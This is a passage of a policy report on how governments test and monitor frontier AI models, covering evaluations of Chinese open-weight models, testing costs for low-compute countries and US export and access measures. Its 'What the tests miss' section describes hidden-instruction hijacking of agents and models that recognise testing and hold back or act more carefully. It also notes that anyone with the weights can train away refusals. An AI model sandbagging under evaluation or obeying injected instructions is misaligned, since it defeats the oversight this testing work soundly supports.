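The results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both Astra models for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn this rating by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra did almost exactly this, apart from the foothold.

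At the median price, all twelve runs would have cost about $2,000, so building such a test costs more than running it. The models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. An institute needs a harder range to tell the next models apart, and it may need a new one every few months.

### Three levels of access

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release only because OpenAI cooperated. An institute that works with the developer can have the safeguards switched off and report a danger while there is still time to act. Cooperation is also the only one of the three levels of access that covers models a company has decided not to release. But the developer chooses who gets access. When Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, Axios reported that the National Security Agency and CAISI had access and that CISA, the agency responsible for defending American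 civilian networks, did not. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework for access before release. The British government has no such order to rely on with American companies, and neither government can expect a Chinese developer to volunteer access.

After release, any office can open an account and test the model as a customer. The office gets the same version as the public, with all its filters, which is right for checking the safeguards but poor for measuring capability, since the filters may block the test. The company also runs the model on its own servers, so it can record the questions, change the model between tests or close the account. CAISI avoided the online services of Z.ai and DeepSeek when it tested their models, and warned that tests through those services might give different results.

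The office can download an open-weight model's parameters and run its own copy. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 on rented chips, after first repeating two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. Nobody outside the office sees the test questions, and the office can test the same copy again a year later. It can also train the model to stop refusing requests, as can anyone else with the parameters. CAISI left the refusals in place, so its results may understate what a determined user could get GLM-5.2 to do.

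This kind of testing needs some hardware. The security company Irregular tested its own copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fills the memory of about 20 H200 chips, or three ordinary AI servers.

Downloaded parameters can also help to check a foreign developer's compute. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so at 6 FLOP per parameter the amount of text that would bring it to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is:

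10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

The parameters don't show how much text Moonshot used. But if the company said it had trained on 30 trillion tokens, officials would know that the model was well above the threshold, whatever Moonshot said about its chips.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025. The first evaluation, of several DeepSeek models, was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so after such a statement it has to show that its methods are fair. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

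The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published in May, used nine benchmarks in five fields. Six of them show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

| Benchmark | Type of task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School mathematics competitions | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
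| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model is close behind on the first three and far behind on the others. CAISI had not published PortBench, and it used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen, so developers had little chance to train for either.

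To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities into points on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

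CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that it matched models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked them for their results, although the mix could still happen to suit American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared. The 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's earlier models behind on cost as well as capability.

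In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, and CAISI tested it with its British counterpart, UK AISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's parameters. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted.

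Kimi K3 got to step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, but Kimi K3 did so in none.

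Two weeks earlier, CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 had listed the model's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The later score of 24% is nearly three standard errors higher, so the difference probably comes from the test setup. Published error margins usually cover chance variation between tasks or runs, but not differences in setup.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

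Capability lag puts such comparisons into months. An analyst finds the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight model on the same tests, and counts the time between the two releases. For GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, the answer depends on who did the testing:

| Tests | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
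| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The 3.4-month figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index. The estimates differ even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lags by 2.2 months on that chart and eight months in CAISI's evaluation.

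The chart shows the lag shrinking from nearly 10 months around December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch AI's estimates are longer. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking, an estimate published in October and based on GLM-5.3. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months since January 2026.

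Some of the disagreement is about which skills count, because open-weight models are closer to the frontier in some fields than in others. The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not. The newsletter Interconnects says that the leading Chinese developers probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, but that their models are strong. Another issue says that an average over many benchmarks can hide one very weak result. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on hacking challenges would be easy to overlook in an average that included its mathematics scores.

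Even a single range can give two estimates of how far a model lags behind others. Kimi K3 first completed The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview did, but its average of 17 steps was closer to the 16 that AISI had measured for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older than Kimi K3. The average is the better guide because Kimi K3 completed the range in only one of ten attempts and could easily have failed in all ten.

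Lag also measures only how long open-weight models took to catch up with past closed models. If an open-weight model in June matches the closed models of February, the lag is four months, however much the closed models have improved since. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An office that uses the lag to tell hospitals or banks how long they have to prepare should use the short end of the range for hacking, not an average over all fields.

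A model that is months behind the leading ones can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### What the tests miss

A good result on a safety test may depend on how the testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. The results were similar for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to follow. None of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried ever worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight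 models but not as long as the American closed ones.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Zero Energy had no employees and no internet connection, so it did not look much like a working company. This recognition matters little when a model succeeds, because it can't fake a break-in. It matters more when a model fails or behaves well, because the model could be holding back or being more careful than it would be with a real customer. To check whether a model is holding back, testers who have its parameters can train it briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than such brief training should explain.

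Unreleased models are a larger gap for most governments. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, the model was still unreleased, so an office with only a customer's account could not test it. Measurements of lag also usually leave out unreleased models. If the leading developers use their models internally for three months before release, an open-weight model that is four months behind the best public model is seven months behind the best private one. Chinese developers may also have stronger private models, which an American or British institute cannot test unless somebody leaks them.

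The tests also reflect the concerns of the governments that pay for them. None of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation measures how well a model works in a particular human language or handles tasks such as advising farmers or assessing benefit claims. CAISI's statistics do include results from MMMLU, an older benchmark of exam questions translated into 14 languages, but translated exams don't cover local laws, dialects or slang. A Kenyan official who wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Swahili, or whether it refuses the same dangerous requests in Swahili as in English, will need tests written for that purpose.

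## Monitoring from a country with little compute

Much of a monitoring office's work takes expertise but very little hardware. A test of medical advice in Swahili, for example, needs clinicians and Swahili speakers to write it, but almost any computer can run it. This helps the many governments that have almost no hardware. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's colocation data centre capacity in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Kenya, had 5%.

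A government office in a country with little compute can use its own staff to track how people at home use AI, and it can rent chips to test open-weight models. It depends on companies and governments in the compute hubs for information about unreleased models and large training runs abroad.

### Work that needs no advanced chips

Most countries with little compute get AI as a product that a foreign company has already released. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that tests before release can't fully predict what happens afterwards. They want governments to find out which businesses build AI into their products, what people do with those products, and what harm follows.

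The company that runs a model on its servers usually knows how much its customers use it in each region and industry, while the company behind an app knows more about what its users are trying to do. A government can ask both for totals, which avoids most of the privacy problems of reading people's conversations, although companies may consider the totals commercially sensitive. The totals would not include the use of open-weight models that businesses run on their own machines.

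A survey would fill part of that gap. To estimate the share of businesses that use AI to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a statistics office needs a random sample of about 1,070:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,070

The number is practically the same for Kenya as for the United States, where the Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI.

To track incidents, Stein and colleagues suggest that officials start by collecting public reports of harm, which costs little. Officials could later add an ombudsman who takes citizens' complaints, records from industry regulators, and a legal duty to report major incidents. India may already have such a duty. *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (Business Standard, 2026) cites government sources who said in September that AI safety incidents must be reported to the authorities. Kenya has no dedicated AI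 law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019 (International Science Council, 2026). That act should cover a chatbot that leaks patients' records, but probably not one that recommends the wrong dose.

Collecting incident reports is only useful if somebody acts on them. Stein and colleagues point out that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when a standard corrective action follows. A small office should therefore probably begin with incidents that an existing regulator can act on, such as bad medical advice or automated loan refusals.

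The office can also get information through public procurement, which needs no new technology and often no new law. A ministry that buys an AI product can require the supplier by contract to name the underlying model, announce when it changes and report failures. If all ministries send their contracts to the office, it can see when several ministries depend on the same foreign model.

The office can follow domestic research through papers and public model pages. Further training of open-weight models is harder to see, but a government that subsidises compute can start with the developers it funds. In India, more than 85% of the roughly ₹11 billion in compute subsidies went to developing Indian generative models, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The recipients include Sarvam, BharatGen and Gnani.ai. The ministry that pays the subsidies should already know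 how much compute each received, and it could make future payments conditional on a short report of what they trained. It would still miss companies that rent chips abroad with their own money.

### What a week of testing costs

An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of chip memory in 8-bit format. A server with eight H200s has about 1.13 terabytes, which leaves a little room for the text the model is working on. Renting that server for a week means paying for:

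8 chips × 24 hours × 7 days = 1,344 chip-hours

Rental prices depend on the supplier, chip type and contract length, and they can change quickly, as they did in Asia in November 2026. The table therefore uses three illustrative prices. It includes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which needs three such servers.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | One week, trillion-parameter model | One week, Kimi K3 | Twelve weeks a year, trillion-parameter model |
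|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2,700 | $8,100 | $32,000 |
| $5 | $6,700 | $20,200 | $81,000 |
| $10 | $13,400 | $40,300 | $161,000 |

A team of four to choose, run and interpret the tests would cost $240,000 a year if each person cost $60,000 including overheads. That is about three times the cost of twelve weeks of server time at $5 per chip-hour. During a testing week, the server would cost more than the team, at $6,700 compared with $4,600. But the office would also pay its staff for the other forty weeks, when they write tests, check results and explain them to ministries.

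If salaries were low enough that each person cost $20,000, the team would cost about as much as the chips. A poor country can hire more cheaply than a rich one but pays about the same for compute, usually in foreign currency. It may also struggle to keep engineers who could earn several times as much at a company abroad.

Buying a server makes little sense for an office like this. Eight recent top-end chips at $50,000 each would cost $400,000 before electricity and cooling, about as much as five years of rent at $81,000 a year. By then the chips would be badly out of date. This fits the World Bank's general advice to rent for intermittent work and buy for steady, heavy use.

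The office can save money by reusing other people's tools, such as Singapore's open-source testing platform, Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese developer). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by the French institute INESIA for evaluators with few resources. INESIA recommends working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. For example, a health ministry choosing between two chatbots doesn't need a simulated network to test how well they can hack.

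### Institutes in India, Kenya and Singapore

AI safety institutes' budgets vary widely. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a critique of how AI testing neglects poorer countries, puts the average institute's budget at about $10 million and its staff at a few dozen.

India has spent far less than that on safety. When its government approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it allocated ₹4,563 crore to compute and ₹20.46 crore to "Safe & Trusted AI", out of a total of ₹10,372 crore, according to MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a parliamentary answer from the IT ministry. The safety share is 0.2%, or about $2.3 million at ₹90 to the dollar, which is about $450,000 a year. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gave the same allocation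 in March. The mission as a whole has also spent more slowly than planned. The Takshashila Institution reports that the government cut its estimate for 2025–26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore.

Even $450,000 a year would pay for the four-person team above and its server time, but India's money has gone to research projects, mostly at universities. The first eight covered subjects such as removing information from trained models, reducing bias in healthcare systems and auditing algorithms. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that there were 13 projects by October 2026, and quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complaining that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date".

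The status of India's institute is also unclear. In a call for partners, IndiaAI described the IndiaAI Safety Institute as already established, with a central hub working through universities, companies and ministries. But in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that more projects would follow once the institute was formally constituted. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to release a consultation paper on new rules within a month, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that it had not appeared by 6 December.

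Kenya's institute has published more on testing, in partnership with others. It wrote the Kiswahili (Swahili) section of a joint test of AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The testers gave agents tasks from openly malicious users and from well-meaning users whose instructions were ambiguous or risky, or whose requests could do damage if the agent was careless. Kenya also contributed to an earlier test of how models respond to harmful requests in ten languages.

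Kenya's government has not fully worked out how to finance its AI strategy. *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, puts the cost of the whole strategy at about $1.18 billion. Most Kenyan AI research depends on foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council. A monitoring office that relied on the same sources might find it awkward to criticise its funders' products.

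Singapore is much richer and has a leading role in joint testing. Its institute draws on the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has had a $50 million grant (presumably in Singapore dollars) since October 2022. Singapore AISI's *About Us* says the grant also covers other research, business projects and the training of 100 researchers, so not all of it is for testing. The institute has worked with its Japanese counterpart on how to translate safety tests, with Canada's on whether AI graders are consistent across languages, and with South Korea's on whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also runs workshops for neighbouring countries. Singapore shows that a small country can be good at testing without building frontier models, but most countries with little compute could not afford the same funding.

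### Getting information from the hubs

None of this spending would give an office inside information about OpenAI's next training run. A foreign government can seek that information in several ways, but only two of them can currently create a duty to share it.

| Route | What a low-compute country could get | Who has to share |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Joint tests, methods and training | Nobody |
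| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Reviews of the evidence and a place to raise concerns | Nobody |
| Shared regional institute | Staff and testing at lower cost | Members, if they agree to; no hub |
| Conditions on market access or public contracts | Reports about models sold in the country | Companies that want to sell there |
| Conditions on hosting data centres | Records of chips, power use and customers | Operators of local sites |
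| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Information on risks and incidents, and independent checks | Nobody yet |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India, Brazil and China are not members. According to the network, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks in its first pilot and compared how their settings affected the scores. The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

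In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026). It covers topics like choosing benchmarks, getting a model's best performance and keeping logs, which is useful to an office that is learning to test, and non-members can read it too. But the guidance doesn't give anyone access to a model, and membership doesn't require Britain to show Kenya what it finds in an unreleased model.

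The United Nations includes more countries. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that Kenya helped to establish both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, in which governments discuss AI policy. A scientific panel can tell a small government which risks are supported by evidence, so the government doesn't have to review thousands of papers itself. Neither body can order a company to disclose a training run. The UN also supports a training network, launched in Geneva in July 2026, whose founding members include the Kenyan university JKUAT.

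Regional pooling would mainly reduce costs. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI safety institute that would secure access to advanced compute, test frontier models and set up local teams for problems such as misinformation. If ten governments shared the illustrative office above, with its $240,000 for staff and $81,000 for chips, each would pay about $32,000 a year. They could share the general tests and divide the work on languages. They would have to agree on where to put the institute and whose problems it should examine first. The institute might also hire all the experts from governments that have only a few.

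Countries in a region can also bargain together. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends that countries in the Global South take shared positions on public procurement and on holding global AI companies to account. This could make conditions on market access more realistic, because a developer that reports its training compute to keep its European customers might leave a small market that asked for the same information, and its open-weight models would still be available there. A small country could instead ask for a copy of whatever the developer already sends to the European Commission. It might get one, since complying would take the company very little work.

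India has a large enough market to ask for more, but it may instead rely less on foreign models in sensitive areas. *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier ones. This would not help the government learn what foreign models can do, and people could still use them to attack Indian networks.

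Conditions on hosting data centres work best before construction, when a company still needs land, a grid connection or a tax break. India's latest budget cut taxes on data centres, and a government could offer such a cut only to operators that report their chips and largest customers. A country with few chips may have little to inspect at first, but the condition would apply to any new site from its first day. An operator could threaten to build in a neighbouring country instead, so regional agreement would help here too. Hosting conditions would not give the government any information about training runs elsewhere.

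### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 as a goal for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

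The second and third guardrails would give a low-compute country much of what it lacks, if they applied to governments that have no frontier developers. The proposal doesn't yet specify who would receive an incident report. A report that went only to the developer's home government would leave Kenya no better informed. India and Brazil are members of the G20 and can argue about this directly, while Kenya is represented there only through the African Union.

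Burnham's announcement left the details to AISI, which is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 has no power to enforce its agreements, so a duty to share would need national laws. But Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. The two countries have about 82% of the AI compute acquired since 2022, by Epoch AI's figures, so a compact without them would leave out most of the places where a frontier training run could happen.

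Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and this part of the plan can start without a treaty. An office with four staff could ask AISI for help designing a test, or for a briefing on a model that AISI has examined before release. But AISI might have promised the developer to keep some results confidential.

### Who sets the agenda

Critics of hub-led monitoring object that the countries with the chips also decide what counts as a danger. Their best-documented example is the ten-language safety test. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, examined Kenya's part in the test and classified the project as "extractive collaboration".

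Singapore ran the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its own platform for all ten languages. It also wrote the guide for human graders, built the scoring tools and led the analysis. Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers, wrote the Kiswahili section and were credited as co-authors. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but the study found no record that Kenya had direct access to the models, chose them or had a right to repeat the test. This evidence comes from documents, so it could have missed informal influence.

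India had even less say. The published report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has a section on Telugu, a language spoken by tens of millions of Indians, but lists no Indian institute among the participants. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers". Shrivastava made a similar complaint after the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. He said that India and other countries should also be consulted on the rules.

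The hubs' institutes also have national interests. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would use the network to advocate for American interests, along with high-quality measurement. The two aims can coincide, but a shared standard could also favour tests on which American models do well.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* makes the broader criticism that the institutes were designed to study frontier risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and that none has a mandate to monitor the harm AI already does to people in poorer countries. This description of their work is too sweeping, since Singapore's institute studies emotional dependence on AI and the network has tested models in Kiswahili. But a laboratory test doesn't measure how often a lender's software wrongly refuses loans in Kenya. The Kenyan government would have to collect that information itself, and few hubs have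 much reason to collect it first.

The argument for shared monitoring is that some warnings are valuable whoever chose the test. Eighteen days after AISI finished its Zero Energy test, a bank in Nairobi could learn for free that GPT-6.2 Astra had repeatedly broken into a hardened network. No plausible increase in Kenya's budget would have given its own office access to the model before release. Hackers can attack Kenyan banks from anywhere, so British research on hacking is relevant to Kenya even if Kenyan officials would have prioritised a different subject.

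Relying on such warnings has a weakness, because AISI can decide what to publish and when, and a future British government could decide to publish less. Poorer countries also need their own experts to judge whether a warning applies to them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends that governments invest in university research centres, fellowships and local think tanks. It cites the Global Center on AI Governance, founded in South Africa in 2024, as a think tank that has influenced policy across Africa. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Vaishnaw asked for more than advice, including fair access to compute and data.

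For open-weight models, the network could give its poorer members much more control at little cost. The ten-language test used more than 6,000 translated prompts, or about 600 per language if divided evenly. At three minutes per answer, one person could grade both models' Kiswahili responses in 60 hours. Gemma 2 27B needs only about 27 gigabytes in 8-bit format, so it fits on a single H100. Kenya could rent that chip for a week for $840, at $5 an hour, and repeat its part of the test on Gemma using its own list of harms.

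## Acting on what the monitoring shows

A monitoring office can rarely, on its own, stop a developer. If Kenyan officials found that Gemma gave dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, they could warn hospitals, but only Google could change the official model. To pressure Google, they would need help from a regulator, a court or another government with some power over the company.

### Six means of influence

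| Means | Evidence it needs | How fast it works | Effect on a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Tests of the finished model | Days, if the model is still unreleased | Only on sales in the country |
| Limits on training | Compute records, or tests of unfinished and internal models | Days with an emergency power, months in court | Little, unless its chips are within reach |
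| Refusal of cloud service | The customer's identity, sometimes its work | Hours to days | Strong if it rents chips from a provider the government can order |
| Chip export licences | The buyer, the end user and the intended use | Months or longer to affect total compute | Strong, but mostly on future chips |
| Market access rules | The developer's documents and tests of the model on sale | Days under an existing power, years for a new law | Strong if it wants the market |
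| Diplomacy | Findings that the government can share | Months to years | Depends on the other government |

Conditions on release depend on how quickly the testers can work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The institute thought that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

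Limits on training require evidence from inside the company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would make developers tell the federal government confidentially how far they had automated their own research. If a serious threat still emerged, the government could ask a court to halt development, internal use or sale. A court gives the developer a hearing, but it may be too slow, because Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days on the earlier estimates.

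A cloud provider can cut off a customer much faster. In Johor, DayOne dropped Speedmatrix within ten days of its American listing. Cutting off cloud access has no effect on a developer that owns its chips.

Refusing an export licence works slowly at first, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. But the world's stock of compute grows so fast that if a developer had been keeping pace and then lost access to new chips, after a year it would have only about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

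The EU has the clearest market access rules. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can also act quickly under older laws. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot two days after first sending the company questions. Italians could still download the parameters of DeepSeek's models after the block.

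None of these measures would do much to a Chinese developer that trained on Huawei chips in China and sold only there. To influence such a developer, other governments need China's agreement. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States stop trying to hold back Chinese development by restricting chips, in return for an agreement by both countries to slow frontier AI. China might refuse a slowdown if the chip restrictions stayed in place, because it would remain behind in hardware while giving up its chance of catching up through better algorithms. But the United States would be giving up the measure with the most direct effect on Chinese compute, so it would first need a good way to check that China was complying.

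### Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the American government acted quickly on a finding about a model. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models before release.

Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the framework. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says that an earlier draft, which Trump chose not to sign, had allowed 90 days.

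The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy publication, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorising it, and the order cited none.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that a directive of 12 June suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, and the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

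The measure applied to an American company but had effects worldwide. Customers in Kenya lost access, and their government had no formal say. Read literally, the directive also covered British government testers.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to concerns about hacking.

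While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 models and had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

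The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, although the Center is close to the Democrats and the Foundation is on the right. The evidence that OpenAI was pressured is circumstantial. Nobody has published an explicit threat, but OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after a competitor had lost its best products, and a company in that position hardly needed a threat to feel pressure.

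The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits, which would let a president favour companies he liked or delay those he didn't. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military work, so critics had some reason to doubt its motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", while agreeing that a government should be able to block unsafe releases.

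RANE warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Recent estimates put leading Chinese open-weight models three to eight months behind. The 12 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its broad launch are a small share of that lead, but a routine 90-day delay would be a much larger one.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare by the author of the Center's article, identifies several things that outsiders still did not know:

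- which models the framework covers
- who has access to the framework itself
- whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments

The last point matters most to monitoring offices abroad, because a secret American condition could end British testers' access to unreleased models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

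### The diffusion rule and its successors

The June directive restricted finished models. The United States had earlier tried to manage AI development in nearly every country at once by rationing chips. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers:

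| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Kenya, Malaysia, Singapore and Switzerland | A national cap through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule set the cap for each Tier 2 country at 790 million units of total processing performance. At about 15,800 units per H100:

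790 million ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents

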